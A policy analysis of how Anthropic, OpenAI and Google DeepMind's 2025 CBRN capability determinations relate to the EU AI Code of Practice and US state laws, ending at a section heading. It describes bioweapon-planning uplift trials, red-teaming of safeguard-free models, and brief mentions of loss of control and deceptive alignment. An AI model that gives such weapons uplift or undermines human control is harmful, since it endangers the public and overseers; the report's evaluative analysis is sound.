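# How regulators and international scientific assessments used AI developers' 2025 capability determinations

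## What three developers determined about their models in 2025

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several have published policies called frontier safety frameworks. In them, a company describes abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a named model was close to having such an ability, or that the company could not rule out that it had one.

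During the same months, public bodies were writing rules and assessments for the same class of models. The European Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. California and New York wrote laws for frontier developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An international group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published updates to the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes research on AI risks for governments. Determining how far the drafters used the companies' announcements, or adopted the type of document behind them, requires knowing exactly what the companies decided and on which day.

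### From threshold to safeguards

A capability determination is a developer's stated decision about whether a particular model has reached a level defined in the developer's own framework. The developer may decide that the model has reached the level, that it has not, or that there isn't enough evidence to show it falls short. To make this decision, the developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

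Nobody can test that ability directly, so developers use proxies: question sets, simulated laboratory planning, sessions in which specialists try to draw dangerous material out of the model (red teaming) and, rarely, experiments with human participants. They report the results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides the company's tests into two kinds. Rule-out tests have a fairly low bar, and a model that doesn't clear it is safely below the threshold. A model that clears the high bar of a rule-in test has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human trials and are much harder to run. If a model clears the low bar but not the high one, the scores alone don't establish whether it has crossed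 the threshold.

At Anthropic, a Frontier Red Team writes up the test results, using the best score from any version of the model during training. A separate team criticises the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the capability determination. That decision sets the safeguards, which range from filters on the model's answers to security around its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

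All the CBRN announcements of 2025 were precautionary determinations. In each case, the developer applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, though it had not shown that the model had it.

The three developers made their 2025 determinations under frameworks, documents in which a developer sets capability thresholds, says how it tests for them and lists the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. That same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish frameworks with such thresholds. The format was therefore a shared convention a year before the first of the 2025 announcements.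 A legislature that requires developers to publish such a document is adopting this earlier format, which doesn't by itself mean it has used anything a company concluded about a model in 2025.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment safeguards that it had never activated before. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the CBRN threshold but could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", so it deployed the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It added in its announcement that it might remove or adjust them if further testing cleared the model.

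It is a little unclear how much of this was Anthropic's choice. According to the same announcement, the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the higher safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. On that reading, the company had no option once its tests failed to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Yet the announcement also describes the step as proactive and permitted by the policy. Anthropic had already resolved, after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then, partly to get practice in running them.

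The most concrete evidence was a controlled trial of bioweapon planning. Anthropic recruited outside participants through the firms SepalAI and Mercor and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not lead to underestimating its capabilities. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the steps in acquiring such a weapon.

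The control group averaged 25% (±13). Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42% (±11), and those with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Anthropic reports uplift, the ratio of the assisted score to the control score, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 on the same rubric. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors in the plan.

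According to Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more (or a "raw uplift" of 0.8) would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

That was a reasonable way to read a trial of this size. At the extremes of the published margins, the ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6, so a point estimate of 2.53 is weak evidence that the true ratio was below the limit of 2.8. The trial also could not have shown an uplift of 5, the level Anthropic associated with significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even flawless plans from everyone who had Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4. In practice, the trial could only clear a model or fail to clear it, and it did not clear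 Opus 4. Anthropic also warns that planning on paper is a weak proxy for the real undertaking, where materials, hands-on skill and persistence matter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial.

The rest of the evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 cutoff for ruling the capability in, and 0.72 on the other, between the rule-out and rule-in cutoffs. After three days with the models, Deloitte's red-teamers saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the pathway, along with errors that would have stopped many real attackers. But Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far from the 27 needed to reach the threshold. No model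 could design DNA fragments that both assembled into a working whole and evaded gene-synthesis companies' screening.

Multiple-choice tests added less evidence than you would expect from how many there were. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models have saturated most public benchmarks of this kind, going from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it. Epoch AI makes an exception for the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic was already no longer learning much from it, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the human experts.

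Anthropic made two negative determinations at the same time. It ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, which in the CBRN domain would mean the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside biosecurity expert who spent two days with it judged it unlikely to give other experts a worrying degree of help. Anthropic counted a further test, of creative biology, only as weak evidence. It also kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, a decision that shows how much determinations depend on judgement. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, above the 0.50 rule-out threshold, but Anthropic weighed those scores against the uplift trial and the red-teaming.

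Not every new model gets a new determination. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) explains that the company's policy calls for new evaluations only when a model is notably more capable in risky domains (equivalent to four times the effective compute) or when six months of improvements have accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated checks.

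### OpenAI's two High determinations and one refusal

OpenAI's framework has a level called High, at which a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. In biology, this means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July 2025, the company launched ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in the biological and chemical domain. The introduction to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company chose "a precautionary approach", although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

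Fortune (2025) correctly reported the next day that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. But the article also said this meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

OpenAI's reason was that several minor improvements could together move a model past the High threshold, even if no single test showed when this happened. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and each improvement since then had looked minor by itself. The test results fit that description. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent roughly level with OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tasks that did not depend on searching through many sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten very hard biology questions that reward a thorough literature search, the agent got 4 right, against an average of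 1.5 for o3. In a task about obtaining a pathogen, it could also get past one error that had tended to stop earlier models. It had the best score of any model on questions about repairing faulty lab protocols, but still scored below the median of 42% among PhD scientists.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They were less sure it could help complete beginners, who would still need laboratory skill and judgement, but they did worry about novices with resources and patience. They also noted that the model got some details wrong, which could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

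The label changed how OpenAI argued that a system was safe. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company relied for the first time on its safeguards rather than on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in the same domain. There was even less evidence of an increase in capability. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others, and it led o3 by one percentage point on OpenAI's own new troubleshooting test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability and that the company applied the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. OpenAI had not given o3 the High label in April, although its biology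 scores were about the same. The different label mostly reflected a change in OpenAI's view of where its models were heading, so the High label is not a measurement of capability.

OpenAI did not classify ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking as High in cybersecurity. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 in this area. On challenges set by the security firm Pattern Labs, gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy problems, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.6, released in August 2026, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

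Between the two High determinations, OpenAI made a negative one for gpt-oss-120b, which it released on 5 August alongside the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download these models' weights. The stakes were higher for this determination because once the weights are out, OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw access, and an attacker can retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore tested the larger model twice. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the default version stayed below the company's indicative thresholds for High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI then simulated an attack by using its own training tools to fine-tune the model for biological and for cyber harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even these versions did not reach High in either domain.

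OpenAI also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models can do in biology. It found that on most evaluations, at least one existing open model already scored close to the retrained version. A "cannot rule out" finding would have created a problem for gpt-oss that it did not create for GPT-5, because OpenAI could not have relied on its usual remedy of running safeguards on its own servers. Readers can fairly consider this difference when comparing the definite "did not reach" for the open model with the precautionary High classification for the closed one two days later.

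### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company runs "early warning evaluations" before a model reaches one. When a model meets an evaluation's alert threshold, the company treats it as possibly close to a critical level and studies it further.

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) ("model card" is Google's term for what others call a system card). It covers a version of Gemini that works through several lines of reasoning in parallel. The model had reached the alert threshold for a critical capability level (CCL) called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model is at that level if it can help an actor with few resources enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind had not determined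 whether Deep Think was at the level itself, and the entry in the results table reads "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached". Because the company could not rule this out, it took what it also called a precautionary approach and launched the model with extra mitigations.

Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the baseline odds but saw substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The model's answers to open-ended questions had become more detailed and sometimes more practical, but they did not guide a user through all the bottleneck steps. Google DeepMind withheld its threat models to prevent misuse and published no group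 scores like those from Anthropic's trial, so outsiders have less to check.

In the same card, Google DeepMind judged that Deep Think had reached neither of the two critical levels in cybersecurity, though it had set off the alert for help with cyberattacks, as the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Deep Think solved 3 of 13 hard hacking challenges in one suite and 4 of 12 in another. The AI Agent Index, an MIT survey of agent products, likewise records no critical cyber level crossed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card also reports that Deep Think had not reached the levels for deceptive alignment, the capacity to undermine human control by stealth. On machine-learning research, Google DeepMind answered "no" on full automation and "likely no" on substantially speeding up AI progress.

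### Why the levels do not form one scale

ASL-3, High and the early warning alert are different kinds of thing. ASL-3 is a package of safeguards, and Anthropic's policy separately defines the capability threshold that calls for them. High is a level of capability. The alert signals that a model may be approaching a capability level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company announced | Safeguards: ASL-3 | A capability level: High | A warning below a level: the alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
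| Whom the model would help | People with a basic science or engineering background | A novice | An actor with few resources |
| Harm in the definition | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Severe biological harm | A mass-casualty event |
| What the company left open | Whether Opus 4 has passed the threshold | Whether the model meets the definition of High | Whether Deep Think has reached the critical level |

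The definitions also use different baselines for measuring help. Anthropic compares the model's assistance with what a person could have done using the tools available in 2023, and Google DeepMind compares it with using no generative AI. The definitions refer to different people too (someone with a science degree, a novice or someone short of money), and a model might help one of them more than another. No company tested its rivals' models against its own threshold and published a determination from it, so the announcements can't be used to rank Opus 4, GPT-5 and Deep Think by danger. But within eleven weeks, three companies using different tests each found that they could no longer rule out that their models could seriously help someone with biological or other CBRN weapons.

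### Four kinds of uptake, and the order of events

This report uses four terms to describe how the drafters of a law or scientific assessment treated such an announcement. They *cited* a determination if they named it, or the model and level concerned, in the text. They *mirrored* a determination, or the framework format, if they adopted its substance without naming the source. They *ignored* a determination if it was public before they finalized the text and they neither named it nor adopted its substance. A determination was *unavailable* if the company made it after they had finalized the text, in which case its absence shows nothing.

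Suppose a rulebook went to press on 1 July 2025. It cites Anthropic's determination about Opus 4 if it mentions that Anthropic released the model under ASL-3. It mirrors the determination if it instead requires every developer to apply stronger safeguards whenever tests cannot exclude a CBRN capability. If it does neither, it ignores the determination. A rule that developers must publish thresholds mirrors only the format. The rulebook could not reflect the determination about ChatGPT agent, which came after 1 July.

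In this section, "public" means published. Companies do not always publish promptly. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". The timeline below counts each of the four positive CBRN determinations from the day the company announced it.

| Date | Event | Determinations public |
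|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | 1 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | 1 |
| 17 June 2025 | Experts convened by California's governor publish the California Report on Frontier AI Policy | 1 |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice | 1 |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent as High in biology | 2 |
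| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind reports the CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, having found it below High | 3 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with gpt-5-thinking as High in biology | 4 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | 4 |
| 15 October 2025 | First update to the International AI Safety Report | 4 |
| 25 November 2025 | Second update | 4 |
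| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 4 |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | 4 |

The EU Code came out seven weeks after Opus 4 and one week before ChatGPT agent, so its drafters had access to only the Opus 4 determination. The same was true of the California experts and of the New York legislature in June, and even that determination came late, when most of the writing was presumably done. All four announcements had been public for about a month when California's legislature held its final vote on SB 53 in September. That vote settled the text, because California's governor can sign or veto a bill but not rewrite it. The RAISE Act has two dates because New York's governor negotiated changes to it before signing, which reopened the text after all four determinations were out.

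## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The only CBRN determination the drafters could have used by then was Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, and they did not use it. However, they adopted the kind of document in which Anthropic had set its threshold and made it part of a system in which companies justify their decisions to a regulator.

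### A voluntary code and a compute threshold

The Code is a guide to complying with part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do significant harm across the EU. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code's forty-page Safety and Security chapter explains how a company can meet these requirements, which the Act sets out in a few lines.

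The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which hosts the official text. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them.

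Under Article 55 of the Act, providers benefit from a "presumption of conformity" only if they comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstates the benefit of signing when it says that signatories who abide by the Code receive the presumption. The objectives of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs may therefore still have to defend its risk decisions to the Commission.

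Whether a model falls under the chapter depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models itself. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured every frontier model of the time. Opus 4 would therefore have been within the chapter's scope even if Anthropic had found it harmless.

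Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relatively, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could be below every company's danger threshold and still be among the most advanced in the world. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b was below High would therefore not settle the matter, since High describes a fixed level of potential harm.

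The experts who led the drafting were unhappy with the compute threshold. In a statement accompanying the chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission explore capability-based thresholds. They could not make that change themselves because the Act sets the compute threshold.

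Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list would show that a model had been classified under the Act, but not whether its developer had been able to rule out that the model could help with weapons.

### From framework to tiers

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments, each with numbered measures, for companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. (Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report.) Under the first commitment, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, who is responsible for what, and at which points in a model's life it will run quick tests.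 The company must also disclose whether outside parties, including governments, have a say in its decisions to go ahead with a model.

Measure 1.1 also calls for companies to estimate, for each risk they divide into levels, when they will have a model beyond the highest level that any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys or on forecasts they make together, but they have to explain their assumptions. To make this estimate, a company would need to make the sort of argument that OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent, that small improvements add up, before its models reach the next level.

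The company then identifies the risks its model poses. Appendix 1.4 contains four that every signatory has to address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which include making it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop or use such weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
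- harmful manipulation, meaning help with distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft put privacy in an optional category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* regards the final list as a compromise that mostly favours traditional AI safety concerns. This compromise suits the companies, whose frameworks already concentrated on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

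Measure 4.1 requires companies to define systemic risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. These levels of risk must be defined by what a model can do, though companies may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimated probability of harm. Tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a model could reach the company's highest tier, leaving no further level that would trigger action. For other risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

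Besides defining tiers, the company must explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It leaves a safety margin when applying the tiers, in case the model improves after the tests, the tests failed to reveal everything it can do, or people get around the safeguards.

The Code lets each signatory choose the number of risk tiers, where they lie and how wide the safety margin should be. Two signatories could therefore hold identical models to different limits and both comply with the Code, as long as each could justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

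### Deciding and reporting

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. A model that reaches a risk tier, such as one that could help a novice make a weapon, can still be released if its developer can show that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

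The company records its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 extra business days if the company submits an interim report. Under Measure 7.2, the company gives a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also explains how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced it.

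Measure 7.3 requires the company to supply all test results that bear on the risks, along with the scoring methods and any comparison with human performance. The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results independently. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out. It must also describe the results of its risk modelling, which traces how harm could occur. Google DeepMind, which withheld its threat models for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think from the public, would have to describe the results of such modelling and could black out passages only where national security law required it.

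The public sees much less, because under Measure 10.2 companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. A system card and a Model Report can therefore cover the same tests for different readers, and a determination in one need not appear in the other.

### What the drafters took from company frameworks and what they added

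The core of Measures 1.1 and 4.1 ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, as the three developers' frameworks already did. The Code's definition of CBRN risk is also close to the developers' thresholds, since its phrase "lowering the barriers to entry" covers the same concern about people who lack training or resources.

The Code's clearest addition is the duty to say what level of risk is acceptable and why. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that company frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking capabilities to it and choosing safeguards accordingly. Measure 4.1 requires such a method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic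 scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These criteria differ from the Code's, so the scores don't measure compliance with it, but they do suggest that companies would have to change the substance of their existing frameworks to comply.

The safety margin is a less clear case. Google DeepMind's alerts and Anthropic's rule-out tests already left some room for error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such margins among the things that vary between frameworks. The Code requires every signatory to have a safety margin and justify it.

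The Code's list of compulsory risks is also wider than that of most company frameworks, which dealt with CBRN threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) during 2025. These additions fit the Code's list well, and the Code may have prompted some of them, though the timing alone doesn't establish that.

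### Opus 4 under Measure 4.1

The Opus 4 decision is a hypothetical example of how a company's determination would fit into the Code, because Anthropic released the model before the Code existed. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the Code, Anthropic would first need to define tiers. One would be the CBRN capability threshold that triggers ASL-3. ASL-3 itself is a set of safeguards, so it would go in another part of the Framework, as what the company needs in place once a model reaches that tier. The next tier up could be Anthropic's higher threshold, help for a state weapons programme. The company had ruled out that Opus 4 reached this threshold, so the tier would satisfy the condition that at least one remain unreached.

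The lower tier is harder to make measurable. Anthropic had cutoffs for individual tests, but the results for Opus 4 were mixed and the company used judgement to weigh them. It isn't clear whether a tier that depends on such judgement is measurable in the sense of Measure 4.1. Officials might ask for a rule that determines from the scores whether a model has reached the tier, or they might accept the cutoffs with an explanation of how Anthropic combined the results.

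The Code would also require Anthropic to describe its safety margin and explain why it was appropriate. Opus 4's uplift in the planning trial was about 10% below Anthropic's limit, but the uncertainty in the trial was far larger than that gap. Any margin that properly allowed for this uncertainty would have meant treating Opus 4 as over the limit. Anthropic reached the same conclusion by judgement in May 2025.

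Had the Code applied to the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would probably still have released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but it would have had to justify the decision differently. Anthropic's policy depends on whether the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic said it had not. Measure 4.1 would have required it to determine whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic could have done this without settling whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, provided it showed that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had. The precautionary determination could then have served as a premise in the argument that the risk was acceptable, but most of that argument would have concerned how well the filters and security withstand attack.

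In the Model Report, Anthropic would have to describe the planning trial and the other tests, including Deloitte's grading method, and give all relevant results, including the control group's scores. It would also have to include the random samples, compare the risk from Opus 4 with and without its safeguards, and name conditions that would invalidate the company's justification, such as the discovery of a reliable way past the filters. Its Framework would need an estimate of when the company expected to have a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Since the ASL-3 safeguards would be part of the case for the release, Anthropic would presumably have to redo the assessment and update the report before removing them.

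### Names in the text and the draft of March 2025

The chapter does not mention Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Claude, Gemini or ASL. Measure 3.4 includes "high" and "critical" as sample entries for a risk score or matrix, but these are ordinary risk management terms, unrelated to OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's critical levels. The only outside report on AI that the chapter mentions by name is one from RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights from theft.

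The chairs' statement names OpenAI's o3, "Claude 4 Opus" and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models that have to meet the systemic risk obligations. The drafters therefore knew of Opus 4 by 10 July and considered it covered, but the statement doesn't show that Anthropic's determination mattered to them. The same list includes o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High in biology, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google DeepMind had reported no CBRN alert. All three were their developers' leading models. The statement doesn't mention ASL-3 and isn't part of the Code.

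Comparing the final Code with the previous version is another way to look for influence. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, more than two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The AI Act had set 2 May as the date for the final text, and if the drafters had met that date, they would have had no 2025 determination to draw on.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
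|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Effect of the risk assessment on release | The comparison with the company's criteria would "inform the decision" | The company goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Security | At least SL3, a security level from RAND, or an equivalent | A goal that the company sets, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders |
| Basis for lighter duties | "Safe originator models" | "Safe reference models" and "similarly safe or safer models" |
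| Protection for workers who report risks | A separate commitment | One example of a healthy risk culture |

The change in the second row looks like a real tightening, although the draft left the details to separate documents, so the difference between the commitments may exaggerate it. None of the changes suggests that Opus 4 influenced the drafters. If anything, they moved away from named levels by dropping SL3 as the minimum and letting companies define their own security goals.

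The parts of the final text that most resemble a precautionary determination had precedents in the March draft. One of its drafting principles was that measures should be stricter "for higher risk tiers or uncertain risks of severe harm". The draft also asked companies to separate acceptable from unacceptable risk tiers, as LexisNexis (2025) reported. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a template framework that appears to follow this draft, and its sample wording already includes safety margins to account for uncertainty. The drafters did not need Anthropic's example to call for caution when a company cannot rule out a risk. Measure 3.2 lists human uplift studies, which Anthropic ran on Opus 4, among its sample test methods, but Anthropic had used the same rubric on Sonnet 3.7, so their inclusion does not show that the drafters borrowed from the May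 announcement.

Under the definitions set out earlier, the drafters mirrored the framework format and ignored the determination about Opus 4. "Ignored" is not a criticism, since a text meant to last for years has little reason to mention one model. The determinations about ChatGPT agent, Deep Think and GPT-5 were unavailable to the drafters.

### When one assessment lightens the next

Only Appendix 2 lets an earlier decision about a particular model change what a company has to do later. It allows a company to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model, separately for each risk. The existing model qualifies if it went on the market before the chapter was published, or if its developer has fully assessed it under the Code, found the risk acceptable and submitted a Model Report. The company must also know enough about the reference model,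 and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way from the reference model. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

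If the model passes, the company can skip independent external testing for that risk. It may not need to publish a summary of the Model Report either, and if the model qualifies for every risk, the company no longer has to make the six-monthly updates. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

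The proviso about safeguards would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, with weaker protections than Opus 4 had under ASL-3. To rely on an assessment of Opus 4, the company would have had to show that the missing safeguards made no material difference to the risk from Sonnet 4.

This resembles legal precedent in some respects, because the company has to show that a new case is not materially different from a settled one. If the reference model loses its status, the models that depended on it also lose their exemptions, unless the company finds another reference within six months.

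But with a precedent, somebody with authority has decided the first case. Here the AI Office only has to receive the Model Report, and the finding that the risk is acceptable remains the company's own. A model from before 10 July 2025 doesn't even need that much. Opus 4 meets the first condition by its release date alone, whatever Anthropic determined about it. (A critic could still argue that there are other grounds to think its risks unacceptable, to which Anthropic would presumably reply that it had applied ASL-3.)

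Under the rule, an earlier assessment can reduce a company's duties but can't add to them, so Anthropic's inability to rule out the capability in Opus 4 does not oblige a competitor with a similar model to adopt similar safeguards. Competitors would also find it hard to use the rule to reduce their own duties, because they would need detailed knowledge of the other company's model, so companies will mostly compare new models with their own older ones.

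The rule can diverge from the levels a company assigns to its models, because Appendix 2 does not refer to those levels. OpenAI could have argued that gpt-5-thinking was similarly safe to o3, an April model with about the same biology scores, in the same week that it classified gpt-5-thinking as High. The argument might not have succeeded, since OpenAI would have struggled to claim that nothing material had changed when it had just raised the classification.

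Anthropic's decision not to require new evaluations for Opus 4.1 followed a similar idea but used a looser test than the Code's Appendix 2. Anthropic's policy allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute. Under Appendix 2, a much smaller gain could disqualify a model if its benchmark scores rose noticeably and the risk rose with them.

A company can still use another company's determination as evidence. Under Measure 2.1, signatories consider relevant information about similar models when they identify risks, and Measure 3.1 lists studies of other models' capabilities as a way to gather information. A developer with a model comparable to Opus 4 would therefore have reason to read Anthropic's findings, and the AI Office could fairly ask what the developer concluded from them. This seems to be the most direct use the Code allows for another company's determination.

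### Signatories, company levels and enforcement

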